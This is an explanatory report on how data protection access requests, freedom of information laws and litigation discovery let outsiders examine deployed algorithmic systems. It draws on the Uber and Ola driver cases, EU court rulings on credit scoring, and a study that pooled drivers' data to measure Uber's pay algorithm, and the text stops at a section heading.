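# Legal access requests as a way for outsiders to examine deployed AI systems

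## Three legal routes to information about an AI system

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to set pay, rank job applicants, pick benefit claims for fraud checks and answer questions from the public. The people affected are usually outside the organisation, as are most of the researchers and journalists who study these systems. They see the pay, the rejection or the chatbot's reply, but very little of how the system produced it.

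Three areas of law can force an organisation to hand over information about an AI system. Data protection law lets a person make an access request for the data an organisation holds about them. Freedom of information law lets anybody demand records from a public body. In a lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other, at a stage American courts call discovery. Legislators wrote these laws before today's AI systems existed, and mostly for other purposes, but Uber drivers, welfare researchers and newspaper publishers have since used them to investigate algorithms.

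### Probing from outside and compelled disclosure

The obvious way to study a system from outside is to send it inputs, record the outputs and look for patterns. Auditors call this black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) compare it with two richer kinds. White-box access opens the model itself, including its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour. What they call outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as code, documentation, data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. They found that audits of the most advanced systems had relied mainly on querying, and that both richer kinds allow far more scrutiny.

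The advantage of querying is that the tester chooses the inputs. Someone who suspects a hiring tool of marking down career gaps can submit two CVs that differ only in the gap, whereas a company's old records may contain no such pair. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on the evidence that AI audits need, examines how far this method can go, because companies tightly control any deeper access. But the tester has to be able to reach the system, and a job applicant cannot send an employer a thousand CVs. The tool may also have changed between rejecting someone in March and being tested in June. And querying cannot reveal whether a recruiter looked at the score, who set the pass mark, or whether the company already knew about the problem.

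An outsider can ask for the missing material. According to *Access Denied* (2025), a study of the obstacles that auditors of algorithms face, auditors get data mainly on the terms of the organisation under audit when there are no legal precedents, standards or incentives. Such negotiated access can be generous, but the organisation still decides who sees the data, which data they see, and often what they may publish. Legal compulsion removes only part of that control, because the organisation still searches its own files and an outsider can rarely tell what the search missed.

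What comes back falls into five kinds of evidence, and they support quite different conclusions:

- Records about one person, such as a score, the data behind it and the time of the decision. These establish what happened to that person and say nothing about anybody else.
- Internal documents, such as emails, contracts, risk assessments and test reports. They are the best evidence of what an organisation knew and intended, though their writers are sometimes wrong about how the system works.
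- Code or model files. With a hand-written formula, an expert can recalculate a decision exactly. With a system that learned from examples, the source code explains little without the weights, and the expert also needs the version that was live on the day.
- Bulk logs, the stored records of many uses of a system. For a chatbot these are output logs, the prompts that users typed and the model's replies. Logs are the most direct source for a base rate, meaning how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, provided that the sample is a fair one.
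- Sworn testimony. A witness can explain why somebody chose a threshold that appears in the files without comment, and faces prosecution for lying. The witness can also honestly not remember.

### Access requests

Hanna Reid, an invented applicant from Manchester, applies for a job as a planner at a private logistics company. The company rents a screening tool from an American vendor, and the tool scores every CV. Hanna's rejection arrives eleven minutes after she applies. Her CV has a four-year gap from when her children were small, and she suspects the tool counted it against her.

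Her quickest route is an access request under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Anyone can make a request to a private company or a public body. The request goes to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, which here is the employer. As long as the vendor handles CVs only on the employer's instructions, it just has to help the employer respond.

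Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person to a copy of their data and to know the purposes of the processing, the recipients, the storage period and the source of any data that did not come from them. The controller must also disclose whether it makes automated decisions about them and, at least where it does, supply "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences for them. Courts have been considering for years how much explanation those words require.

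That last entitlement depends on Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person keeps safeguards, typically the right to have a human review the decision and to contest it. An employer that can show that a recruiter really reviewed each score can argue that its decisions were not solely automated and that it need not explain the logic. The UK has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which permit such decisions more widely as long as safeguards exist. Under the amended UK text of Article 15, *Right of access by the data subject*, the duty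 to explain applies to decisions that require those safeguards.

Article 20 adds a right to data portability, which lets people get a copy of their data in machine-readable form. This narrower right covers only data that the person provided, and only where automated processing rests on consent or a contract, so Hanna would get her CV but not the score that the tool derived from it. The right is mostly useful to researchers who want to combine files from many people. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay algorithm, describes requests under Articles 15 and 20 as a complementary source for auditors who cannot access a company's internal systems and would breach research ethics if they scraped personal data without consent.

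Article 12 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) sets the procedure. The controller has one month to respond. It can take two more if the complexity or number of requests makes that necessary, but it must tell the person about the delay and the reasons for it within the first month. It may charge a fee or refuse only if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", and it must show that this is the case. A controller that refuses must give reasons and tell the person that they can complain to the regulator or go to court.

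Two further limits considerably restrict what people receive in practice. The copy must not harm the rights of others, and companies usually raise trade secrets and the privacy of third parties under this limit. The British version now entitles people only to what a "reasonable and proportionate search" finds.

Hanna can probably use the request to gather evidence for a discrimination claim. The law firm Clifford Chance's *UK-based Uber drivers launch Dutch court proceedings to obtain Uber's algorithm* (2020) described the right as independent of the requester's purpose, and noted that people in the UK had long used it for a "fishing expedition" before suing. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since set one limit, in a case where an Austrian resident signed up for a German optician's newsletter, sent an access request thirteen days later and claimed at least €1,000 when the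 optician refused. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) held that a controller can refuse even a first request if it proves that the person wanted only to manufacture a claim for compensation. A record of many such requests, each followed by a claim, counts as evidence of this. A worker who wants to find out whether an employer treated her unlawfully has a quite different purpose.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that could make access requests easier to refuse. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the draft would let a controller refuse a request or charge for it when somebody abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) would require proof of the abuse only to a "reasonable level". *Workplace Data Abuses Could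 Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed rules to four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim. They concluded that employers could treat gathering evidence for a dispute as an improper purpose, and that workers would find such results harder to repeat.

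The proposal would also loosen Article 22 by letting a controller call an automated decision necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objects that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions.

It is unclear how much of this will become law. A June 2026 draft from the member states, the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), gave more weight to abusive intent that the controller can demonstrate, which is closer to the Court's test, and kept the change on automated decisions. The member states settled their position in October, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament's in February. Negotiations between the two will follow, and the result will not bind the UK.

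Hanna might receive her CV as the software parsed it, a score of 41 out of 100, a timestamp, a rejection code and two paragraphs on the factors the tool considers. If the parsed file contains a field for months out of work, she has learned that the software records gaps in employment. She will not receive other applicants' scores, so she cannot show that the tool treats women worse than men. The company may not know either. Clifford Chance pointed out that some gig-economy platforms hold no data on race or gender, to avoid direct discrimination claims, so nobody can detect indirect discrimination.

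### Freedom of information requests

Freedom of information laws bind only public bodies, so the logistics company and the vendor can both ignore a request. But Hanna's city council rents the same screening tool, which gives her a public body to ask.

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone, of any nationality and without giving a reason, ask a public authority for recorded information it holds. The authority has 20 working days to respond. It can refuse a request that is vexatious or that would take more than 24 hours of staff time for central government, or 18 hours for most other bodies (£600 and £450 at the official rate of £25 an hour). It can also withhold a record under a legal exemption. The exemptions for trade secrets, commercial harm and law enforcement apply only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the interest in disclosure. A dissatisfied requester can ask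 the authority for an internal review, then complain to the Information Commissioner, then appeal to a tribunal. Hanna cannot use the Act to get her own file, because requests for one's own data fall under data protection law.

In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 covers federal executive agencies but not Congress or the federal courts. States have their own public-records laws, which apply to requests about police departments and school districts. Any person may file a request under the federal act. The agency has 20 working days to decide, with ten more in unusual circumstances, though backlogs often stretch the wait to months or years. The act's nine exemptions cover material such as trade secrets and confidential business information, internal deliberations, and certain law enforcement records. A requester appeals first within the agency and can then go to a federal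 district court, where the agency must justify what it withheld.

French law is more explicit about software. Since 2016 its code on relations between the public and the administration has listed source code among the administrative documents that anyone can request. A person affected by an administrative decision can also ask for the main rules of any algorithm used to make it. If the public body does not reply within a month, the request counts as refused, and the requester must go to an independent commission, the CADA, before suing in an administrative court. Public bodies can withhold information to protect business secrets, the security of computer systems or the detection of offences. The last ground matters a great deal for algorithms used to detect fraud.

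All these laws cover only records that already exist, so an agency does not have to run a new test or write an explanation on request. It also cannot release records it never had, and a council that rents software will seldom hold the code. British law also covers information that a contractor holds on an authority's behalf, but this usually does not include the vendor's own engineering files. Experienced requesters therefore ask for documents from buying and running the system, such as the tender, the contract, the privacy impact assessment, the user manual and any accuracy tests.

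Hanna could reasonably hope to get the contract, an impact assessment and a vendor's summary of bias tests with some figures blacked out from the council. If the manual shows that customers can switch a penalty for career gaps on or off, she has learned something she could not have learned from her access request. The council does not know whether her prospective employer had switched it on.

### Discovery

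Only a party to a lawsuit can use discovery, and in American federal courts the suit must usually survive an early motion to dismiss before the parties exchange much evidence. The plaintiff has to plead facts that make the claim plausible, often without the documents that would prove it. Suppose Hanna had applied to the company's American office, filed the required charge with the federal employment discrimination agency, and then sued in the United States for sex discrimination. The score and the council's manual would help her get past a motion to dismiss.

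The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure then entitle her to any non-privileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Privilege mainly protects confidential communications with lawyers. To judge proportionality, the court considers the importance of the issues, the amount of money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit. With AI systems, disputes are usually about burden rather than relevance, because one request can cover millions of stored records.

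Her lawyers would begin with document requests, which cover databases, source code and model files as well as paper. The company has 30 days to respond or object. Her lawyers can subpoena the same material from the vendor, even if she has not sued it. They would then take depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. Each side gets ten unless the court allows more, and each is normally limited to one day of seven hours. If the other side lists topics in advance, the company must prepare somebody to testify about them on its behalf, so it cannot offer an employee who knows nothing.

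If the company refuses, Hanna's lawyers must first try to settle the disagreement and can then ask the judge to compel an answer. A party that defies the order risks sanctions, from paying the other side's costs to having the court treat disputed facts as proven or enter judgment against it. Parties usually can't appeal a discovery ruling immediately, so in practice the trial court's decision on what the other side sees is final. Parties must also keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a judge can issue a preservation order that forbids deletion. The harshest penalties for losing electronic data require a finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data.

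Discovery alone could give Hanna all five kinds of evidence. With two years of scores for every applicant, her expert could compare men's and women's scores and recalculate them without the penalty for gaps. Emails might show that the vendor had run the same comparison and set the results aside, and a deposition could establish who made that decision.

The public, however, may see none of this. Courts routinely issue protective orders that restrict who may view the material and what they may do with it. Orders covering source code often let only named experts read it, on a computer with no internet connection. Outsiders learn only what the parties file openly or present at trial, and most civil cases end before trial, many in a confidential settlement. Such litigation also takes years and usually costs far more than an individual can pay, unless a lawyer works for a share of the winnings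 or an organisation funds the case.

Continental European courts give litigants much less access to evidence than American courts do. In Germany, a party generally has to identify a particular document and persuade the judge to order its production, and lawyers do not conduct their own depositions. England and Wales require broader disclosure of documents, but pre-trial questioning under oath is exceptional there too. European workers therefore have to rely on access requests for some of the information that Americans can get through discovery. The drivers in Clifford Chance's account did this in July 2020, when they went to court in Amsterdam to gain insight into Uber's algorithm, hoping to prove that the company was their employer.

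## What courts say must be explained: Uber and Ola drivers and an Austrian credit score

Most of the drivers who sued in Amsterdam worked in Britain, and one worked in Portugal. They went to a Dutch court because Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, controlled their drivers' data from the Netherlands. The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, supported them, as did Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps platform workers get their data. ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory* encouraged all gig workers to register with Worker Info Exchange for a group access request.

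Six Uber drivers wanted their data and an explanation of how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings. Four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems flagged them for suspected fraud. Three drivers made similar requests to Ola, two on 23 June 2020 and one on 5 August (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). They asked for their data as a CSV file, which any spreadsheet program can open. Ola sent some digital files and copies of documents, and it had a privacy statement that described its data processing in general terms. The drivers thought this was far from complete.

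### The District Court rulings of March 2021

Uber objected that the drivers were abusing the right of access because they really wanted evidence about their employment status. The Amsterdam District Court rejected this argument on 11 March 2021, finding that a further interest in the data, such as preparing a lawsuit, did not make a request abusive.

The drivers still got only part of what they asked for. Both companies had to disclose passengers' ratings without identifying the passengers. Ola also had to disclose the information behind each driver's "fraud probability score" and "earning profile". But according to Eurofound's *Ola does not need to provide further information or data to drivers*, the court considered the demand for all other personal data too general. It also let Ola keep the file format it had used.

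The drivers' clearest success was over pay deductions. Ola's software deducted earnings for rides it flagged as invalid, with no human involved, and the court classed this as an automated decision. Ola therefore had to tell drivers the main criteria and the role each had played in the decision, so that they could check whether a deduction was correct.

Uber did not have to explain how it allocated rides. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making* describes Uber's "batched matching" system, which groups nearby drivers and passengers and then looks for the best pairings within the group. The court held that the right to an explanation did not apply because these pairings had no legal or similarly significant effect on drivers. This finding is hard for drivers to overturn because they see only the rides the app offers them, not the ones that went to others.

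The court also refused access to the opinions that Uber's staff had recorded about drivers. BDK Advokati's *Dutch court clarifies the limits to the right of access* criticises the judgment for leaving it unclear when an opinion about a person counts as that person's data. The deactivated drivers lost their main argument because the court believed Uber's claim that employees had reviewed the cases before closing their accounts.

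Drivers did better in another Amsterdam case that year, when the court ordered Uber to reinstate and compensate five British drivers and one Dutch driver whom the company had accused of fraud. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*, this was a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not contest the claim, so nobody had to show the judge how the fraud detection worked.

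### The appeal and the test for human review

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned much of this on 4 April 2023. It ruled on Uber's matching system, "upfront pricing" (which fixes the price before the ride) and average ratings, and on Ola's fraud scores, earning profiles and ride allocation. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a legal commentary on the three judgments, the court granted most of the requests, and only one driver did not get the explanation he had asked for.

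The deactivation case depended on whether people had made the decisions. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human review must be more than a formality, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. Uber had told the drivers that its decisions were final, and its messages to three of the four did not specify what they had done wrong, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Turki reports that, for three of the drivers, the court found that nobody had heard their side and that Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to depart from the automated outcome. The court concluded that the review was not much more than a "purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court.

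This put the burden on Uber. A driver cannot prove that an employee in another country spent ten seconds on a file or always agrees with the software, but the company can produce its instructions to reviewers, the information on their screens and the share of cases in which they overrule the software. If courts expect such evidence, a company can no longer avoid the duty to explain by stating vaguely that "a specialist team reviews every case".

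The court also had to decide which decisions that duty covers. Article 15 mentions automated decisions under Article 22 and then requires meaningful information "at least in those cases". The court read this as covering only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, although it accepted that the Dutch wording could include others. Metikoš finds the reasoning weak, since "at least" in the English version can just as well refer to automated decision-making in general. He notes that Austria's data protection authority had taken the broader view in 2020. The narrow reading matters most where an algorithm largely determines the result and a person approves it, because the people affected may get no explanation.

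Where the duty did apply, the Court of Appeal required the companies to disclose the factors they had taken into account and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", with enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. For a deactivation, that might mean telling the driver that the system had considered cancelled trips and location data, and given more weight to the cancelled trips. Legal scholars had disagreed for years about whether the GDPR required such explanations. According to Metikoš, Sandra Wachter and her colleagues argued in 2017 that companies only had to describe in advance how a system generally works. The court instead required reasons for decisions the companies had already made.

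Uber and Ola also argued that an explanation would expose their trade secrets. Dutch law allows a company to refuse access when refusal is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others, but the court held that withholding everything was neither. The companies could give partial information about their algorithms and still protect the rest.

The court was also stricter about file formats than the District Court had been. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had one month to comply and that a PDF did not count as a structured, machine-readable file. The file format had some practical importance because researchers later combined the files of hundreds of drivers to study Uber's pay algorithm.

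### Whether Uber complied

In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order for two of the deactivated drivers. Penalties of €4,000 a day, with no upper limit, had by then reached €584,000. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, the only new information Uber had supplied was about the human review that the Court of Appeal had already dismissed. Uber had disclosed nothing about the profiling, the factors or the logic behind the automated part of the decision, and it argued again that the decisions were not automated. The judge thought it possible that Uber was "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business model.

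This account comes from the union, which had supported the case, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records the same finding of non-compliance. Much less is publicly known about what Ola did after the appeal.

Other drivers had trouble even making a request. In December 2023 the Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber €10 million, partly because the data request form was several steps deep in the drivers' app, under menu labels that made it hard to find.

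More than three years after their case began, two drivers had a court order and a growing penalty payment, but still no explanation of why software had flagged them. The files that other drivers obtained have been more useful. In 2026 WIE International, a Dutch foundation, brought a collective action against Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries. It claims that Uber's automated pay-setting and ride allocation break the prohibition in Article 22. Its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, includes a preliminary damage estimate by the consultancy Oxera, based on trip data from access requests. Oxera concluded that 48% of the drivers in its Dutch data and 66.7% of those in its British data had lost income. The foundation commissioned these figures, and no court has tested them yet.

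### When a score is itself a decision

In the Amsterdam cases, the companies that calculated the scores also acted on them, but often a different organisation does each. In Germany, a lender turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, calling them a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

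If that were right, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. The lender would have to explain its decision without knowing how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) in December 2023. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises the ruling as holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person.

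The test depends on what the recipient does with the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low, which made the answer easy. The answer is less clear if a recruiter rejects 80% of the candidates with low scores and interviews the rest. Anyone relying on the ruling needs to know how often people depart from the score, and an access request for one person's data will not usually reveal that. Courts also have not settled how far the reasoning applies when a company's own employees use a score that the company produced, as at Uber. But the ruling weakens the defence that a human made the final decision.

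### What explanation a person can demand

The *SCHUFA* judgment left open what an explanation must contain. That question reached the Court in a case from Vienna, where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company sued, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough.

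The company's answer made little sense. It said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score indicating very good credit, yet the operator had refused her a €10 contract on the basis of the company's assessment. She could see that something was wrong only because the answer contradicted the refusal. Had the company sent a mediocre score with the same one-line explanation, she would probably have had no way of noticing a mistake.

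When she returned to court to have the judgment enforced, the court appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose her input data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value (ages 30 to 39, for example). So that she could check this information, the company should also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. This is close to what an auditor would ask for, since a formula and a year of scores make it possible to recalculate results and look for cases that do not fit.

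In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a right to an explanation, both of how the automated decision-making works and of the result in their own case. However complex the system is, the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient by itself. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

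The Court also said that if Dun & Bradstreet had made a separate profile for the phone operator, the company had to show it to the customer and explain why its result differed from the score she had received.

The Court went further than the Amsterdam judges on trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance.

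This takes the decision away from the company, but only for people who complain or sue. If a company claims secrecy and the applicant gives up, nobody examines the claim. Even when an authority sees the full formula, the applicant may learn only whether the company's explanation was adequate, and researchers and other customers learn nothing.

### A formula and an explanation of the same result

The difference between the expert's list and the Court's suggestion is easiest to see with numbers. Hanna Reid, the invented job applicant, received a score of 41 out of 100. Suppose that the pass mark was 50 and that the screening tool used this formula, in which e is the constant 2.718:

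score = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

z = −1.3 + (0.10 × years of experience) + (1.5 × share of keywords matched) − (0.018 × months out of work)

Hanna has nine years of experience. Her CV contains 12 of the 20 keywords in the job advertisement, a share of 0.6, and she was out of work for 48 months. This gives z = −1.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.864 = −0.364 and a score of 41.

If the employer sent her only the formula, she could check the result but might still not understand it. Her 48 months out of work had a large effect because the formula applies the weight to every month. But that weight looks tiny beside the one on keywords, so she could easily conclude that the gap hardly mattered.

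An explanation of the kind the Court suggested could be three sentences long: Hanna would have scored 62 without the career break. She would have passed with a break of 27 months or less. She would also have passed with her four-year break if her CV had matched 17 keywords. She would then know what to contest, and she could tell the employer that she spent those four years raising children.

Philosophers and computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. It works even for a model with millions of parameters that nobody can read, because the employer only has to change one input, run the model again and record the new score. Hanna cannot do this herself without access to the tool.

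The employer also chooses which changes to report, which is a weakness. An employer worried about a discrimination claim would much rather send the sentence about 17 keywords, which is true, than the one about the career break. Leaving out the break would probably breach the ruling, since Hanna must be able to understand which of her data the tool used. But the employer could list the break as one factor among several and give figures only for the keywords.

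The formula is more useful to someone investigating the tool rather than one rejection. An expert who has it can calculate the penalty for any career break and, with data on other applicants, estimate how many more women than men the penalty excludes. Hanna's three sentences apply to a CV like hers, so they don't show whether the tool treats a break for military service differently.

Because Hanna lives in Manchester, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would not bind a court hearing her case. British courts can take EU judgments made after Brexit into account but do not have to follow them.

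### The dispute over limiting access requests

Companies have long complained that people use access requests to pressure them. A dismissed employee can demand every email that mentions them, which might take the company weeks to find, and then offer to withdraw the request in return for a settlement. Mondaq's *DSAR abuse after Brillen Rottler* describes a rise in requests that companies see as tactical, and reports that many companies welcomed the Court's judgment of 19 March 2026 on the optician's newsletter, *Brillen Rottler* (C-526/24). The GDPR gives repetitive requests as its example of "excessive" ones, but the Court held that even a single request can be excessive because of its nature, as Inside Privacy's *EU court defines limits to the GDPR right of access* explains.

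The ruling probably helps companies less than they had hoped. datenschutz notizen's *When access requests become abusive* describes the threshold for abuse as strict and predicts that companies will find it difficult to meet. The Uber drivers' requests would not have come close to that threshold, because the drivers had worked for the company for reasons unrelated to data protection law and wanted information they could use.

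The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would cover far more requests, because employers could treat gathering evidence for a dispute as an improper purpose. Uber made essentially this argument in Amsterdam and lost. According to the trade union study that Turki reports on, Uber would probably have a better chance under the new text, both on access and in defending its automated fraud detection.

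The Commission presents the package as a way to cut costs and estimates that it will save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). That estimate covers the whole package, including changes to cookie rules and the AI Act, so it does not show how much abusive access requests cost. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment. More than 100 civil society organisations have called the proposal a covert attempt to dismantle protections.

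The strongest argument for letting workers use access requests to gather evidence is that those in countries without American-style discovery may have no other way to get it. In Italy, the first platform worker recognised by a court as an employee had used information from an access request as evidence. The complaint about tactical requests is also reasonable, but it is mostly about the work of searching through emails. Sending a driver the factors behind a fraud flag takes little work for a company that already knows them. A rule based on the requester's purpose would let employers resist both kinds of request.

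A less obvious change in the Commission's proposal is that information would not be personal data for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person. A vendor that scores CVs under reference numbers could then argue that it holds no personal data about the applicants, even though the employer can look up every name. The member states rejected this change in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they want to keep the current definition of personal data and clarify the rules on pseudonymised data, where names are replaced by codes.

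The European Parliament was still working on its position in November. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores the amendments by their effect on privacy. Until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text, a company in the EU can refuse a worker's request as abusive only if it meets the standard in *Brillen Rottler*.

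## 258 Uber drivers pool their data to measure the pay algorithm

One driver's file from Uber cannot show whether a bad month was bad for everybody, or whether Uber pays other drivers more for similar trips. Answering those questions requires files from many drivers.

James Farrar, an Uber driver in Britain, founded Worker Info Exchange in 2019 partly to collect drivers' data. He and three other drivers had spent almost a year asking Uber for their hours and GPS records, with little success. Responsible Data's *Data rights for workers in the gig economy* (2019) describes his plan to combine the data of people who work for the same app. He had to collect the data one request at a time because the UK had not adopted the GDPR provision that lets a non-profit take legal action for a whole group.

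A change in how Uber paid drivers later made the collection much more useful. Uber used to set fares by time and distance and keep a fixed commission, first 20% and then 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the UK by that summer. Uber's software now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using location, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber has not disclosed. The app does not show drivers the fare, and Uber forbids them to ask passengers about it. But the files that Uber sent in response to access requests included the fare.

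Reuben Binns, Jake Stein and colleagues at the University of Oxford used those files for *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, published in June 2025. They pooled the data of 258 drivers, covering 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

### From access requests to a dataset

Each driver signs an affidavit allowing Worker Info Exchange to make the request and receive the reply. Uber typically sends 40 to 45 files per driver, about 35 of them spreadsheets from different parts of its systems. To work out what the columns meant, the researchers used Uber's guidance document, compared the columns with drivers' weekly earnings statements, and asked drivers whether their reading made sense. Fifteen drivers also came to a session where they discussed draft graphs and helped decide what to measure.

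Some of the files recorded almost a decade of a person's movements, so Worker Info Exchange did the first cleaning in its office, on one laptop that only a senior employee could use. Software then removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's ID with a code. The driver or Worker Info Exchange could trace the code back to a person, but the researchers could not. The Oxford team received the combined data only after this step. They have published data and code so others can check the analysis.

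The researchers next had to calculate Uber's cut, the share of the passenger's fare that does not go to the driver. The fares and payments were in separate files, and Uber had not included a trip number to connect them, so the researchers matched them by timestamp. Suppose one file shows a £20 fare for a ride that ended at 18:42, and the other shows payments of £13 at 18:43 and £6 at 19:10. The £13 probably belongs to the £20 ride, which makes Uber's cut 35%. If the £6 were the right match, the cut would be 70%.

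The researchers do not report how often such matches go wrong. The older data are somewhat reassuring, though, because until February 2022 the payments file also listed Uber's commission at the same time as each trip, and the commission always equalled the advertised rate.

### What happened to hourly pay

A driver's hourly rate depends on which hours are counted. Uber counts the time a driver spends going to a passenger and carrying them. A British employment tribunal also counted time spent logged in and available for work, and the UK Supreme Court upheld this in 2021. At the session with drivers, participants called the graph based on the tribunal's definition "the real line".

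Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell 14% under the tribunal's definition, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Under Uber's definition, it fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the difference between the two measures comes from waiting time. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. These figures are before fuel, insurance and maintenance costs.

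The researchers adjusted for inflation with the Retail Prices Index, which usually runs higher than Britain's main measure of consumer prices. With the main measure, the fall would probably look smaller, and on Uber's definition it might disappear.

Average pay can also change because different people are driving, so the team looked separately at 114 drivers who had data throughout the year before and the year after the change. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change and did not clearly differ in hours or experience, but the drivers who earned more afterwards tended to accept slightly more of the jobs they were offered.

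Average pay among the 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The researchers call this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, although £1.45 is less than £3.14. The two comparisons may treat inflation differently, since the researchers mention adjusting for it only in the comparison of all drivers. The count of 93 out of 114 would also depend on this adjustment, because a driver whose pay rose by less than prices is worse off only in real terms.

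### How a steady average can hide a larger cut

In the study's data, Uber's mean cut stayed at about 25% of the fare after it introduced dynamic pricing, consistent with its statement that its share had remained stable, but the median cut rose to 29%. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its cut tended to be higher on expensive fares.

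Five invented trips show how these findings fit together. Under the old system, Uber would have taken 25% of each fare.

| Passenger's fare | Driver's pay at a fixed 25% cut | Uber's cut under dynamic pricing | Driver's pay under dynamic pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | £3.75 | −5% | £5.25 |
| £10 | £7.50 | 20% | £8.00 |
| £15 | £11.25 | 29% | £10.65 |
| £20 | £15.00 | 36% | £12.80 |
| £50 | £37.50 | 45% | £27.50 |
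| **£100** | **£75.00** | **mean 25%, median 29%** | **£64.20** |

The mean cut is still 25%, but Uber now keeps £35.80 of the £100 instead of £25. The mean weights the £5 and £50 trips equally, so Uber's small loss on a cheap trip offsets its large gain on an expensive one.

The real data show a similar shift. The amount Uber kept from fares after paying drivers rose 38%, from £8.47 per hour of driving between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Uber has other costs to cover from this amount, so it is not profit. The earlier period includes the pandemic, and the researchers do not say whether they adjusted for inflation, which was high between the two periods. The comparison of Uber's cuts on cheap and expensive trips does not have this problem, because all those trips took place under the same pricing system.

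Uber and the researchers also define the cut differently. Suppose a £20 ride pays the driver £13, and Uber gives the passenger a £4 discount. The researchers would say Uber took £7, because it chose to offer the discount and had valued the trip at £20. Uber deducts discounts, so it would say £3. It also deducts charges such as tolls, which the researchers could not match to trips. Around the start of 2025, Uber began showing drivers its average weekly cut by its own definition, but it still does not show them its cut of each trip.

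### Whether pay became harder to predict

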